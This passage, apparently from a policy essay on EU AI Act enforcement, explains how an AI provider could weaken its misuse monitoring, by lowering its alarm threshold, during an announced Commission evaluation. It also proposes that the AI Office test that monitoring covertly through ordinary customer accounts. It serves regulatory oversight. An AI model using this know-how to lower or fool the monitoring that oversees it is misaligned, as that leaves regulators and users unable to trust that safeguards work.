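A provider can also prepare for a test it knows is coming. When the Commission requests access for an evaluation, its decision has to specify the technical means and a time limit, so the provider could lower its alarm threshold until the test is over. The AI Office could instead open ordinary customer accounts, send its cases over three months and then ask for the alarm records from that period. It would have to be sure of its legal basis, because requests that imitate a cyberattack break most providers' terms of use. If the provider suspended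 the accounts because of those requests, the Office would have evidence that some part of the monitoring works.
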